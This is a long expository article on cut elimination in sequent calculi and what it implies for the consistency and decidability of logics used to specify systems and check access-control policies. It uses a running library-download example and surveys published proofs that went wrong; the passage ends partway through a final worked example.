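# Cut elimination and the consistency and decidability of logics for specifying and verifying systems

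## Sequents, the cut rule and what a verification logic must guarantee

Cut elimination is a theorem about formal proofs. It states that anything a given logic can prove with lemmas, it can also prove without them. Logicians call the step that uses a lemma the cut rule. Gerhard Gentzen published the theorem in 1935 for classical logic, the logic of ordinary mathematics, and for intuitionistic logic, which omits the law of excluded middle ("A or not A"). Others have since proved it for many more logics, including several designed for computer security. The theorem interests people who verify software because it is a common starting point for showing that a logic is free of contradiction and, with further work, that a program can decide which formulas the logic proves.

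### Specifying a system and proving it correct

Specifying a system in a logic means writing down, as formulas, what the system should do. Verifying it by proof means deriving those formulas from others that describe the system itself. In *Lecture Notes on Propositional Logic and Proof*, Pfenning (2024) distinguishes doing this before a program runs, by proving that it will respect a security policy, from doing it while the program runs, by stopping any action that would break the policy.

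Access rules give the smallest examples. Garg (2007), in *An Introduction to Proof-Carrying Authorization*, uses the digital library of the ACM, a society of computer scientists, as an example. The library lets every student download articles and trusts subscribing universities to identify students. Garg writes each policy as a formula, using the connective "says" to record who asserts what. A user named Alice can download an article if the formulas together imply that the ACM says she may.

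A cruder version, without "says", is enough here. Let *s* stand for "Alice is a student", *t* for "Alice is on the staff" and *d* for "Alice may download". The policy is the two formulas s → d and t → d. The university certifies s ∨ t without disclosing which is true. The library should serve her if d follows from these three formulas. Checking a program property works the same way, with formulas about the program's steps in place of the policy and the property in place of d.

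### Checking a proof, deciding provability, checking a model

Software that "uses logic" to settle such a question may be doing one of three different jobs, and readers can easily mistake a claim about one for a claim about another.

The easiest task is checking a proof that somebody else supplies. The checker confirms that each step is an instance of a permitted rule. This requires no search and, according to Garg, takes time linear in the size of the proof.

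Deciding whether a formula is provable at all is much harder, because nobody has supplied the proof and there may be none. Garg's illustration is a file that a user may read as the system's administrator, as the file's owner, or by the owner's permission. The program guarding the file may have to explore all three possibilities, while Alice normally knows which one applies to her. For the full logic in Garg's notes the problem is undecidable: no algorithm answers every case. Even in classical propositional logic, which has no quantifiers, it is hard in the worst case. (Garg calls that case NP-complete. This seems to be a slip, since NP-complete is the problem of finding truth values that make a formula true; provability is the complementary problem and is co-NP-complete.)

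The remaining job is checking one model against a formula. A model is a structure in which every formula has a definite truth value. In the propositional case, it is an assignment of true or false to each letter. For example, the formula (s ∨ t) → d is true when s is false and t and d are true, but it becomes false if d is changed to false. Engineers mostly work with larger models, which are finite-state descriptions of a circuit or protocol. A tool either confirms that the model has a given property or returns a counterexample. The University of Washington's *An alternative* gives a typical question, which is whether the system can ever enter an error state. This technique is called model checking, and Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis won the 2007 Turing Award for their work on it.

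*Introduction to Proof Theory* (De and van der Giessen, 2024) states the two theorems that connect provability with truth in models for classical logic: soundness (whatever is provable is true in every model) and completeness (whatever is true in every model is provable). Deciding whether a formula is provable therefore decides whether it is true in every model. A model checker tests the formula in only one model, so a result of "true" does not show that the formula is provable. For systems that keep responding to their surroundings, Uribe, in *Combinations of Model Checking and Theorem Proving*, treats model checking and proof as the two main approaches to verification, with complementary strengths. Pnueli, in *Deductive vs. Model-Theoretic Approaches to Formal Verification*, reports a feeling in the field that really large systems will need both. Cut elimination is a result about proofs,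 so a claim that a logic is decidable because of it is a claim about provability.

### Sequents and their rules

Gentzen's format for proofs works with sequents. A sequent Γ ⇒ Δ has a collection of formulas Γ on the left and another, Δ, on the right, and it reads: from the assumptions Γ, at least one formula of Δ follows. It therefore has the same meaning as a single implication, from the conjunction of everything in Γ to the disjunction of everything in Δ. An empty left side means that there are no assumptions. An empty right side means that the assumptions are contradictory, and the sequent with both sides empty, written ⇒, is simply false. Alice's request becomes the sequent

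s → d, t → d, s ∨ t ⇒ d.

The calculus below has the connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and a constant ⊥ for falsehood; ¬A abbreviates A → ⊥. Γ and Δ are multisets, so repetitions matter but order does not. A rule lets us infer its conclusion from its premises, and a proof is a tree of these inferences whose leaves are sequents that need no premises.

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
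| Initial | none | A ⇒ A |
| ⊥L | none | ⊥ ⇒ |
| ∧L | A, B, Γ ⇒ Δ | A ∧ B, Γ ⇒ Δ |
| ∧R | Γ ⇒ Δ, A and Γ ⇒ Δ, B | Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∧ B |
| ∨L | A, Γ ⇒ Δ and B, Γ ⇒ Δ | A ∨ B, Γ ⇒ Δ |
| ∨R | Γ ⇒ Δ, A or Γ ⇒ Δ, B (either will do) | Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∨ B |
| →L | Γ ⇒ Δ, A and B, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′ | A → B, Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ |
| →R | A, Γ ⇒ Δ, B | Γ ⇒ Δ, A → B |
| Weakening, left | Γ ⇒ Δ | A, Γ ⇒ Δ |
| Weakening, right | Γ ⇒ Δ | Γ ⇒ Δ, A |
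| Contraction, left | A, A, Γ ⇒ Δ | A, Γ ⇒ Δ |
| Contraction, right | Γ ⇒ Δ, A, A | Γ ⇒ Δ, A |
| Cut | Γ ⇒ Δ, A and A, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′ | Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ |

Each connective has a left rule, for using it as an assumption, and a right rule, for proving it. Most of these rules are easy to guess. For example, one proves A ∧ B by proving both A and B, and uses A ∨ B by arguing by cases. The left rule for implication is less obvious. Pfenning first tries a simpler one, which lets a proof use B once both A and A → B are among the assumptions, and shows that it is too weak. The sequent (p → p) → q ⇒ q is valid, but p → p is not among the assumptions, so the simpler rule never applies. The rule in the table requires a proof of A instead, and here A is p → p, which is easy to prove.

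Weakening and contraction are structural rules, which apply regardless of the connectives in a formula. Weakening adds a formula that the proof did not need. Contraction merges two copies of a formula into one. Contraction can complicate proof search, which applies the rules from conclusion to premises, because in that direction it can copy a formula any number of times.

With all these rules, the propositional calculus is classical and can be called LK, Gentzen's name for his version. The intuitionistic calculus, LJ, has the same rules, but no sequent may have more than one formula on the right, which forces Δ to be empty in →L and cut. Gentzen's original calculi also have rules for "for all" and "there is", treat negation as a separate connective, and include a rule for reordering formulas.

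The restriction changes which formulas are provable. Pfenning gives the example p ∨ (p → q). A proof in LK starts from p ⇒ p, weakens it to p ⇒ p, q, and applies →R to get ⇒ p, p → q. Two uses of ∨R turn both formulas on the right into p ∨ (p → q), and contraction merges them. LJ does not allow a second formula on the right, so a proof would have to establish either ⇒ p or ⇒ p → q, and neither is valid. Access-control logics often build on the stricter, intuitionistic logic, as Garg's does.

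### One sequent with a cut and without

The cut rule combines a proof of A, called the cut formula, with a proof that uses A as an assumption. The conclusion no longer contains A. In Alice's case, a natural lemma is (s ∨ t) → d, "anyone affiliated with the university may download". A librarian might prove it once from the policy and then apply it to each incoming certificate. The whole proof is as follows.

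1. s ⇒ s (initial)
2. t ⇒ t (initial)
3. d ⇒ d (initial)
4. s → d, s ⇒ d (→L, from 1 and 3)
5. t → d, t ⇒ d (→L, from 2 and 3)
6. s → d, t → d, s ⇒ d (weakening, from 4)
7. s → d, t → d, t ⇒ d (weakening, from 5)
8. s → d, t → d, s ∨ t ⇒ d (∨L, from 6 and 7)
9. s → d, t → d ⇒ (s ∨ t) → d (→R, from 8: the lemma)
10. s ∨ t ⇒ s ∨ t (initial)
11. (s ∨ t) → d, s ∨ t ⇒ d (→L, from 10 and 3: the use of the lemma)
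12. s → d, t → d, s ∨ t ⇒ d (cut, from 9 and 11)

Line 12 repeats line 8. The first eight lines already prove Alice's sequent without a cut, and lines 9 to 12 turn the result into a general rule and then apply that rule to get the same result back. Both proofs have only one formula on the right of each sequent, so they are valid in LJ as well as LK. The cut-free proof is shorter here only because the example is so small. When a proof makes substantial use of lemmas, the cut-free version is usually longer, sometimes enormously so.

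### Gentzen's theorem and the subformula property

In a 1932 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Proof Theory*, Gentzen set himself the task of proving that arithmetic is consistent. He began with purely logical reasoning, using natural deduction, a format close to the way mathematicians argue. He found that he could remove detours from intuitionistic proofs but not from classical ones. He therefore developed sequent calculus, where a single argument worked for both logics.

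*Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1969), the English translation of Gentzen's 1935 paper, calls the theorem the *Hauptsatz*, or "main theorem". The theorem states that one can transform every LK or LJ proof into a cut-free proof of the same final sequent. The transformation moves cuts upwards through the proof until they disappear. Gentzen described the resulting proofs as "not roundabout", meaning that they use no concept that is absent from what they prove.

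Put another way, the theorem is that cut is an admissible rule, meaning that adding it to the other rules makes nothing new provable. This is weaker than saying that cut abbreviates some combination of the other rules, which is false, as De and van der Giessen explain. If we assume ⇒ a and a ⇒ b without proof, where a and b are atomic, cut derives ⇒ b but the other rules cannot. Cut elimination needs proofs of both premises because it works by taking those proofs apart.

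The subformula property makes "not roundabout" precise: every formula in a proof is part of some formula in the sequent proved. Comparing premises with conclusions in the table shows why. In the rules for ∧, ∨ and →, the premises contain A and B where the conclusion contains the compound built from them, and all other formulas in the premises reappear unchanged in the conclusion. In weakening and contraction, every formula in the premise also appears in the conclusion. So every formula in a premise is part of some formula in the conclusion, and repeating the comparison from the bottom of the tree upwards shows that every formula in the proof is part of some formula in the final sequent.

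Cut is the only exception. The formula A appears in both premises but need not occur in the conclusion, even as part of another formula. In the proof above, (s ∨ t) → d is not part of s → d, t → d, s ∨ t or d. A cut does not have to break the property, though. In Gentzen's own example, a proof that "nothing is F" implies "everything is not F", the cut formula "something is F" does occur within the result. Someone searching backwards from the conclusion cannot tell from the rule what A should be. As Pfenning remarks, it could be any formula.

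The earlier argument that LJ does not prove p ∨ (p → q) relied on the Hauptsatz, which allowed it to ignore cut when considering the possible last steps of a proof. If the last step were a cut, its premises could contain any formula.

Cut elimination is a theorem about a set of rules, and two calculi for the same logic can differ on it. A claim that a logic "has cut elimination" is therefore incomplete unless it names the calculus. Gentzen noted that several of his rules are redundant once cut is available and that he kept them for the sake of the theorem. For example, replacing ∧L with the initial sequents A ∧ B ⇒ A and A ∧ B ⇒ B gives a calculus that proves the same sequents as the old one when cut is allowed, but it cannot prove (p ∧ q) ∧ r ⇒ p without a cut on p ∧ q.

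### Why a verifier wants consistency and decidability

A logic is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, which in a sequent calculus usually means the empty sequent or ⇒ ⊥. In LK and LJ, if either of these is provable, so is the other, since weakening the empty sequent gives ⇒ ⊥, and cutting ⇒ ⊥ with ⊥ ⇒ gives the empty sequent. Weakening can also add any assumptions on the left of the empty sequent and any formula on the right, so an inconsistency makes every sequent with a conclusion provable. One could then prove that any program meets any specification, and a proof checker would accept the proof because each step follows the rules. This holds for the usual logics, in which a contradiction implies everything, but some logics are designed to block that step.

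A consistent logic does not protect against a contradictory policy. If the library bans Alice by adding d → ⊥ and changes nothing else, its assumptions imply ⊥. One can then prove anything from them, including that Alice may delete the catalogue. The error is in the policy, so proving theorems about LK or LJ will not reveal it.

A logic is decidable if an algorithm can always halt and determine whether a given formula is provable. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that classical predicate logic, which adds quantifiers to LK, is undecidable. A program can still list all its provable formulas, so a systematic search will find a proof if there is one, but may run forever if there is none. This is a problem for an access system, because the requests that should be refused are the ones that may never get an answer. A time limit forces an answer, but a refusal may then only mean that the search ran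 out of time.

Some systems can do without decidability. In proof-carrying authorization, as Garg and Pfenning describe it, the person who wants access finds the proof and the guarding program only checks it. This works when the requester knows why the request is legitimate. But a tool that has to tell an engineer that a design does *not* follow from its assumptions must do the search itself.

Cut elimination can be used to argue for a logic's consistency and, with further conditions, its decidability. *Stateful Authorization Logic*, which introduces a logic for policies that depend on a system's changing state, relies on reasoning of the first kind when it counts the admissibility of cut among the results that validate the logic's foundations. For decidability, Genovese and Garg, in *New Modalities for Access Control Logics*, use a sequent calculus that is not only cut-free but also terminating.

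## How to prove that cut can be eliminated

Gentzen's proof of the Hauptsatz gives a procedure for rewriting proofs, which replaces a cut with other cuts that are smaller in some respect and repeats this until none remain. Most cut-elimination proofs for later logics follow the same plan, and errors in them tend to occur at the same few steps.

### Three kinds of cut

If a proof contains cuts, at least one of them has no other cut above it. It is enough to show how to remove such a cut, since we can then remove all the cuts one at a time, working down from the top of the proof. So suppose that Γ ⇒ Δ, A and A, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′ both have cut-free proofs. The next step depends on the last rule in each proof.

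The easiest case is a cut against an initial sequent. If either premise is A ⇒ A, the conclusion of the cut is the same as the other premise, so the cut is unnecessary. A cut is also unnecessary if the last step in one of the two proofs added A by weakening. That proof never used A, so one can leave A out and weaken in whatever else the conclusion needs.

If the last rule in the proof of one premise worked on some formula other than A, the cut can move up past that rule. For example, suppose the left premise C ∨ D, Γ ⇒ Δ, A comes by ∨L from C, Γ ⇒ Δ, A and D, Γ ⇒ Δ, A. We can instead cut each of these with the right premise, then apply ∨L to the two results. This replaces one cut with two, but each has a shorter proof above it on the left.

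That leaves cuts where both premises have just introduced the cut formula. With a conjunction, the proof ends like this:

1. Γ ⇒ Δ, A
2. Γ ⇒ Δ, B
3. A, B, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′
4. Γ ⇒ Δ, A ∧ B (∧R, from 1 and 2)
5. A ∧ B, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′ (∧L, from 3)
6. Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ (cut on A ∧ B, from 4 and 5)

Line 4 puts A and B together and line 5 takes them apart again. The new proof keeps lines 1 to 3 and uses A and B separately:

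4. B, Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ (cut on A, from 1 and 3)
5. Γ, Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ, Δ′ (cut on B, from 2 and 4)
6. Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ (contraction, from 5)

A cut on A → B likewise becomes a cut on A followed by a cut on B. For example, the cut on the librarian's lemma from the previous section, (s ∨ t) → d, becomes a cut on s ∨ t and a cut on d. Each has an initial sequent as a premise, so both disappear, leaving the first eight lines of the original proof, which contain no cut.

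### Why the rewriting stops

We measure a cut by its size, which is the number of connectives in the cut formula, and its total height, which is the sum of the heights of the two proofs above the cut. The height of a proof is the length of its longest branch. We compare two cuts by size first, and by total height only if the sizes are equal. Moving a cut upwards keeps its size and lowers its total height. Reducing a cut on A ∧ B produces cuts on smaller formulas.

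Formula size must be compared before proof height. In the new proof above, the cut on B is below the cut on A, so the procedure has to remove the cut on A first, and the resulting cut-free proof may be much taller than anything in the original. The added height doesn't matter because B is smaller than A ∧ B. The height can increase only when the size decreases, which can happen only finitely many times. Between those decreases the height can only fall, so the process ends.

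The lecture-notes chapter *Cut elimination* varies the argument slightly by removing the cuts on the largest formulas first. Each pass through the proof then lowers the maximum size of the cut formulas.

### Contraction breaks the induction

The argument so far has ignored contraction. Suppose that the right premise, A, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′, comes by contraction from A, A, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′. The obvious remedy is to cut twice:

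1. Γ ⇒ Δ, A
2. A, A, Γ′ ⇒ Δ′
3. A, Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ (cut, from 1 and 2)
4. Γ, Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ, Δ′ (cut, from 1 and 3)

Contractions then merge the extra copies of Γ and Δ, but the whole proof of line 1 now occurs twice. The upper cut is acceptable because it has the same cut formula and a lower total height. The lower cut also has the same cut formula, but its total height need not fall, because its right premise is line 3 and nothing limits the height of the cut-free proof that the procedure finds for line 3.

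Gentzen got round this by proving a stronger theorem, about a rule he called mix and others call multi-cut. Mix lets us infer Γ, Γ′ ⇒ Δ, Δ′ from Γ ⇒ Δ with any number of copies of A added on the right, and Γ′ ⇒ Δ′ with any number added on the left. A contraction above a mix can then be skipped, because the mix can remove the extra copy of A. Cut is the special case with one copy on each side, so eliminating mix eliminates cut.

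Mix complicates the last kind of cut. When both premises have just introduced A ∧ B, other copies of A ∧ B may remain in them. One first removes those copies with mixes of lower total height, then cuts on A and B. Goré and Ramanayake, in *Valentini's cut-elimination for provability logic resolved*, also object that mix is not a rule of the original calculus, so the proof has to go through a larger one. According to Negri and von Plato, in *Cut elimination in sequent calculi with implicit contraction*, Gentzen himself could not use mix in his 1938 consistency proof for arithmetic, because two mixes cannot always be swapped.

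The other common repair is to redesign the calculus so that it has no contraction rule but contraction is still admissible and doesn't make proofs taller. For classical logic, this takes a few changes to the table in the previous section. Initial sequents may contain extra formulas, the two premises of a rule share their contexts, and ∨R keeps both A and B in its premise. Every logical rule then becomes invertible, meaning that if its conclusion has a proof, its premises have proofs that are no taller.

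Suppose a proof ends with two copies of A ∧ B on the left, and its last step introduced one of them. The premise of that step contains A, B and the other A ∧ B. Inverting ∧L on this remaining copy gives a second A and a second B without increasing the height. By induction on the height, the two As and the two Bs can be contracted, and one use of ∧L then gives a single A ∧ B. Intuitionistic logic needs more care, because not all its rules are invertible. A standard version of the calculus repeats A → B in the left premise of →L. Negri and von Plato explain that the reduction then cuts first on the repeated copy, at a lower height, and then on A and B.

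### Proving it through models

Another method uses models instead of rewriting proofs. It shows that the calculus with cut is sound and that the calculus without cut is complete. The completeness proof usually builds a countermodel from a failed attempt at a cut-free proof. By soundness, anything provable with cut is true in every model, so by completeness it has a cut-free proof.

Proving completeness without cut is often much easier than rewriting proofs to remove it. Goré and Ramanayake call it trivial for provability logic, where the rewriting argument caused trouble for decades. But a completeness proof only shows that a cut-free proof exists, and *Cut elimination* points out that it gives no method for turning the original proof into one. A systematic search would eventually find a cut-free proof, but it would make no use of the original. Authors often call the existence claim "cut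 admissibility" and the procedure "cut elimination". Admissibility is enough for proving consistency or for searching for proofs without guessing lemmas.

A semantic proof requires models that fit the logic, and a newly designed logic may not have any. Lahav and Zohar, in *Cut-Admissibility as a Corollary of the Subformula Property*, show that one can sometimes derive them from the rules. They add a third truth value, "undetermined", for formulas that a proof is not allowed to cut on. Cut is admissible if one can always replace the undetermined values with true or false without violating a rule.

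### Criteria that spare the case analysis

A calculus with twenty rules has hundreds of pairs of last rules to check, and most of the cases are dull. Several logicians have therefore looked for conditions on the rules that guarantee cut elimination for every calculus that meets them. The best known are Nuel Belnap's from 1982, for display calculi. These calculi replace the comma with several structural connectives and have reversible rules that can isolate any part of a sequent on one side of the arrow.

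Belnap gives eight conditions for eliminating cut. The formulas in a rule's premises must be parts of formulas in its conclusion, which gives the subformula property. Three more conditions require formulas that a rule merely carries along to keep their shape, stay on the same side, and not multiply from premise to conclusion. A formula that a rule introduces must stand alone on its side. Two conditions, one for each side of the arrow, require a rule to remain correct when any other structure replaces a carried formula. Finally, a cut on a formula that both premises have just introduced must reduce to cuts on smaller formulas.

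One can check the first seven conditions by inspecting the rules, so only the last involves rewriting proofs. Most of the proof relies on the two replacement conditions, which allow a cut to move past any rule in a single general step, without a separate case for each rule.

Rasga (2007), in *Sufficient Conditions for Cut Elimination with Complexity Analysis*, reviews several later sets of conditions and adds one that an algorithm can check. It covers versions of classical, intuitionistic and linear logic and the modal logic S4. Such conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so cut may still be eliminable from a calculus that fails them.

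Cut elimination is usually used to prove the subformula property. Lahav and Zohar ask when the subformula property also implies cut elimination. It does not in general. Suppose, as in the previous section, that initial sequents such as p ∧ q ⇒ p replace ∧L, and ones such as p ⇒ p ∨ q replace ∨R. Then proving p ∧ q ⇒ p ∨ q requires a cut, for instance on p. Since p is a subformula of the sequent proved, the proof has the subformula property even though it contains a cut.

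The inference does hold for two large families of propositional calculi. Rules in the first family place no restriction on the other formulas in the sequent, as in LK, while rules in the second have the restrictions typical of intuitionistic logic. In both, each rule must introduce exactly one formula and build it from smaller ones, which excludes the example with p ∧ q ⇒ p. The first family includes the core of primal infon logic, a logic designed for access policies.

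A simple test also establishes the subformula property for calculi in that family. A calculus passes if, whenever a right rule and a left rule can introduce the same formula, their premises together yield the empty sequent by cuts alone. For ∧, the right rule has premises ⇒ A and ⇒ B, the left rule has premise A, B ⇒, and two cuts are enough. This is the same reduction of A ∧ B as before, without the surrounding formulas.

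### A calculus that needs its cuts: S5

Modal logics add □A, "A is true in every possible world", and ◇A, "A is true in some possible world". In S5, a common choice for modelling idealised knowledge, every world is possible from every other. The usual sequent calculus for S5 has a rule for inferring Γ ⇒ Δ, ◇A from Γ ⇒ Δ, A. It also has a rule □R for inferring Γ ⇒ Δ, □A from Γ ⇒ Δ, A if every formula in Γ and Δ begins with □ or ◇. Such formulas have the same truth value in all worlds, so a proof of A from them holds in every world.

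The sequent p ⇒ □◇p is valid because, if p is true at one world, every world can reach a world where p is true. But it has no cut-free proof. The last step cannot be □R, because p begins with neither □ nor ◇. Weakening would have to start from ⇒ □◇p or p ⇒, neither of which is valid, and contraction only produces more copies of the same formulas. Pinto and Uustalu (2011) note in *Relating Sequent Calculi for Bi-intuitionistic Propositional Logic* that there is a short proof with cut. Both p ⇒ ◇p and ◇p ⇒ □◇p have cut-free proofs, and a cut on ◇p joins them.

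The standard procedure fails here when it moves the cut upwards. The rule □R derives ◇p ⇒ □◇p from ◇p ⇒ ◇p. Cutting earlier, against ◇p ⇒ ◇p, gives p ⇒ ◇p, and □R no longer applies because p has replaced ◇p on the left. Belnap's replacement conditions exclude rules like this □R, whose correctness depends on the form of the neighbouring formulas.

### Richer sequents and what they cost

The calculus has nowhere to keep a fact about the present world while it reasons about another. A hypersequent provides this by placing several sequents side by side, separated by bars. In S5 each one stands for a world, and the proof becomes:

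1. p ⇒ p | ⇒ (initial, because of the first component)
2. p ⇒ | ⇒ ◇p (to prove ◇p in one world, prove p in any world)
3. p ⇒ □◇p (to prove □◇p, prove ◇p in a new world about which nothing is assumed)

Nested sequents arrange the components in a tree, which suits logics where some worlds are accessible only from certain others, such as logics of time. Labelled calculi attach the name of a world to each formula, as in x : A, and state which worlds are accessible from which. Labels can therefore describe any graph of worlds, not just a tree. Lyon (2025), in *Nested Sequents for Intuitionistic Multi-Modal Logics*, prefers nested sequents where a tree is enough, because the proofs are generally shorter and use less notation. Goré and Ramanayake object to labels on principle, because labels bring models into what they think should be a theory of proofs.

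Proof search with richer sequents also requires more computation unless one designs it carefully. *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents* (2026) notes that naive search with nested sequents typically takes at least exponential time and space. Restoring cut elimination also does not guarantee decidability. Lyon proves cut elimination uniformly for a class of logics, but also shows that no single algorithm can take any logic in the class and any formula and decide whether the formula is valid in that logic.

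Some rules in a rich format may also be cuts under another name. Goré, Postniece and Tiu (2008) gave a nested calculus for bi-intuitionistic logic (discussed below) in which cut is redundant, but Pinto and Uustalu show that its special "unnest" rules amount to certain kinds of cut. This is not an error, since these cuts are of a limited kind, but it makes "cut-free" a weaker description than it sounds.

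One can also keep ordinary sequents and allow only analytic cuts, which are cuts on parts of the sequent to be proved. The cut on ◇p above is analytic. *A theory of cut-restriction* (2022) studies when cuts of a restricted kind are enough. Restricting cuts may take less work than the other solution for someone who mainly wants to limit which formulas a search must consider.

### Published proofs that went wrong

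In provability logic, or GL, □A means "A is provable in Peano arithmetic". Its characteristic rule lets us infer □Γ ⇒ □A from □Γ, Γ, □A ⇒ A, where □Γ is Γ with a □ before every formula. Cut elimination is difficult because □A appears in the premise as well as the conclusion. Reducing a cut on □A to a cut on A requires first removing □A from that premise, and the natural way to do so is another cut on □A. The new cut's formula is no smaller, and its total height need not be lower.

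Daniel Leivant proposed a proof in 1981, and Silvio Valentini soon found a counterexample to it. Valentini's own proof, from 1983, added a third measure called width, which roughly counts the uses of the GL rule above a cut that still carry the cut formula. The very short published version treated only the difficult case and stated that width made no difference to the others. But Goré and Ramanayake found that some routine steps can increase the width of cuts lower down.

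Valentini's sequents were also sets, so his proof had no explicit step for merging two copies of a formula. Anders Moen later claimed that the procedure could run forever with multisets and an explicit contraction rule, and other logicians began looking for new proofs. Goré and Ramanayake concluded in 2008 that Moen had tested a different transformation, already known to be inadequate. They showed that the increases in width do not invalidate Valentini's argument and extended it to multisets. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (2026) describes the matter as settled by a later machine-checked version.

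Some of the replacement proofs also had problems. In *Syntactic Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic GL via Nested Sequents*, Maniwa and Kashima (2025) argue that Francesca Poggiolesi's 2009 proof has a gap, because its third measure can increase when the procedure moves part of the tree. They repair the proof by removing the unwanted □A from the premise before reducing the cut, using a separate procedure that needs cuts only on A. The usual induction on size and height then works without a third measure.

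In bi-intuitionistic logic the theorem itself was false. Cecylia Rauszer introduced the logic in the 1970s by adding to intuitionistic logic a connective A ≺ B, roughly "A without B", and claimed that cut was admissible in her sequent calculus. In 2003 Pinto and Uustalu found a counterexample:

p ⇒ q, r → ((p ≺ q) ∧ r).

In the standard calculus, the only useful last step is →R, which in this logic must discard the other formulas on the right, including q. Without q, the premise is not valid. A cut on p ≺ q avoids this because its premises, `p ⇒ q, p ≺ q` and `p ≺ q ⇒ r → ((p ≺ q) ∧ r)`, both have cut-free proofs. As in S5, the cut cannot be eliminated because a rule restricts its neighbouring formulas, which stops the cut from moving past it. Goré and Shillito report in *Bi-Intuitionistic Logics* that the counterexample also casts doubt on work by Tristan Crolard, who believed he had found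 a new proof of Rauszer's result.

### What machine checking adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, so no case can be skipped because it resembles another. *Verified and Optimized Implementation of Orthologic Proof Search* (Guilloud and Pit-Claudel, 2025) uses the proof assistant Coq to check cut elimination for orthologic, a weaker relative of classical logic. Although the calculus is small, more than 500 combinations of last rules arose, and the finished proof still has about 200 cases. One of these was missing from the published proof, a contraction case in which a premise still contained a second copy of the cut formula. The Coq theorem is also a function that takes a proof and returns a cut-free one.

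Formalization can also show that a definition makes no sense as it stands. Jude Brighton's newer proof for GL relied on every sequent having a derivation of maximum height. In *Cut-Elimination for Provability Logic by Terminating Proof-Search*, Goré, Ramanayake and Shillito (2021) observed that this is false if sequents are sets in the usual sense, because one can apply →R to ⇒ p → q, keep p → q in the premise, and repeat this without limit. They switched to multisets, restricted the rules so that search must end, and checked a simpler proof in Coq. In *A new calculus for intuitionistic Strong Löb logic*, Shillito, van der Giessen and colleagues (2023) did the same for a related intuitionistic logic, using one measure to show both that search terminates and that cut is admissible.

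Machine-checked proofs cover some logics better than others. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) identifies only a few machine-checked developments that use richer sequents for provability logics, including a labelled calculus and a system with infinitely deep proofs. A proof assistant also checks only the theorem it is given, so the theorem does not cover a tool that implements slightly different rules.

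### What to check in someone else's proof

- Find the exact list of rules, and find out whether sequents are lists, multisets or sets. If they are sets, work through a case where the premise of a rule still contains the formula that the rule introduces.
- See whether the theorem allows extra assumptions. If a policy enters the calculus as new initial sequents, the procedure may be unable to remove cuts on its formulas, as with ⇒ a and a ⇒ b in the previous section. Placing the policy on the left of the sequent, as in Alice's example, avoids the problem.
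- For every rule that restricts or discards neighbouring formulas, try to move a cut above it. This is where S5 and Rauszer's calculus fail.
- For each connective, carry out the reduction when both premises have just introduced the cut formula, and repeat it with a spare copy of that formula in each premise.
- Ask of every new cut which number has gone down. If the proof has a third measure, check it in the routine cases too.
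- In a calculus with richer sequents, look for structural rules that do the work of a cut.
- Try a few short valid sequents by hand, especially ones that combine connectives with different restrictions. The counterexample to Rauszer's claim has three letters and three connectives.
- If the proof is machine-checked, read the definitions of the rules and the statement of the theorem, and compare them with the calculus that the software uses.

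## How a cut-free calculus proves consistency, and where the argument stops

If cut is admissible in LK, checking the rules is enough to show that LK is consistent. The empty sequent, ⇒, has no formula on either side, but every rule except cut has at least one formula in its conclusion. Initial sequents and ⊥ ⇒ contain formulas, each logical rule puts a compound formula into its conclusion, weakening adds a formula, and contraction turns two copies of a formula into one. Cut can derive the empty sequent from ⇒ A and A ⇒, but if cut is admissible, anything provable with it is also provable without it, so the empty sequent has no proof. The same argument works for LJ.

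The argument requires that no rule except cut can end in the empty sequent and that cut is admissible. Proving admissibility is the hard part. The condition on the rules is quick to check, but it shows very little by itself, because many inconsistent calculi also satisfy it.

Leaving cut out of the calculus permanently does not avoid the problem, because anyone who proves a lemma and then uses it relies on cut. If cut is not admissible, there may be proofs of A and of A → B but none of B, so people who combine results from separate proofs can reach conclusions that have no proof in the calculus.

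### Axioms added to the calculus

Suppose we add two axioms to LK, ⇒ p ("p is true") and p ⇒ ("p is false"). A single cut on p then gives the empty sequent, so the calculus is inconsistent. But the empty sequent has no cut-free proof, since neither axiom is empty and no rule other than cut can produce an empty sequent. Searching for a cut-free proof of the empty sequent would therefore not reveal the inconsistency.

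Cut elimination can also fail when the axioms are consistent. The axioms ⇒ a and a ⇒ b from the earlier example can both be true, yet proving ⇒ b from them requires cut. So a failure of cut elimination doesn't show that the axioms are inconsistent, only that this argument can't be used to prove them consistent.

Negri and von Plato (1998), in *Cut Elimination in the Presence of Axioms*, restore the theorem by turning axioms into rules that act on atomic formulas on the left of the sequent:

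| Axiom | Rule |
|---|---|
| p | from p, Γ ⇒ Δ infer Γ ⇒ Δ |
| p → q | from q, Γ ⇒ Δ infer p, Γ ⇒ Δ |
| p ∨ q | from p, Γ ⇒ Δ and q, Γ ⇒ Δ infer Γ ⇒ Δ |
| ¬p | infer p, Γ ⇒ Δ from no premises |

The first rule allows a proof to drop the assumption p, because p is an axiom. With the rules for p and p → q, one can prove ⇒ q without a cut: start from q ⇒ q, infer p ⇒ q, then infer ⇒ q. (In the full version, the premise of the rule for p → q repeats p, so that contraction stays admissible.)

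Cut elimination still holds because the new rules never introduce a formula on the right. The hard case is when rules have just introduced the cut formula in both premises. If a new rule has introduced an atom p in the right premise, no rule can have just introduced p in the left premise. The cut can therefore move up on the left until it reaches an initial sequent or another sequent that makes it unnecessary.

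With the contradictory axioms p and ¬p, the result is instructive:

1. p ⇒ (rule for ¬p)
2. ⇒ (rule for p, from 1)

Cut is now admissible, but the calculus is still inconsistent. This time the other half of the argument fails, because the rule for p can have the empty sequent as its conclusion. Cut elimination alone therefore does not imply consistency. After the conversion, however, a cut-free search can find the contradiction.

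The same happens with the library that bans Alice and changes nothing else. Its policy consists of s → d and t → d, the certificate is s ∨ t, and the ban is ¬d. As rules, they give:

1. d ⇒ (ban)
2. s ⇒ (rule for s → d, from 1)
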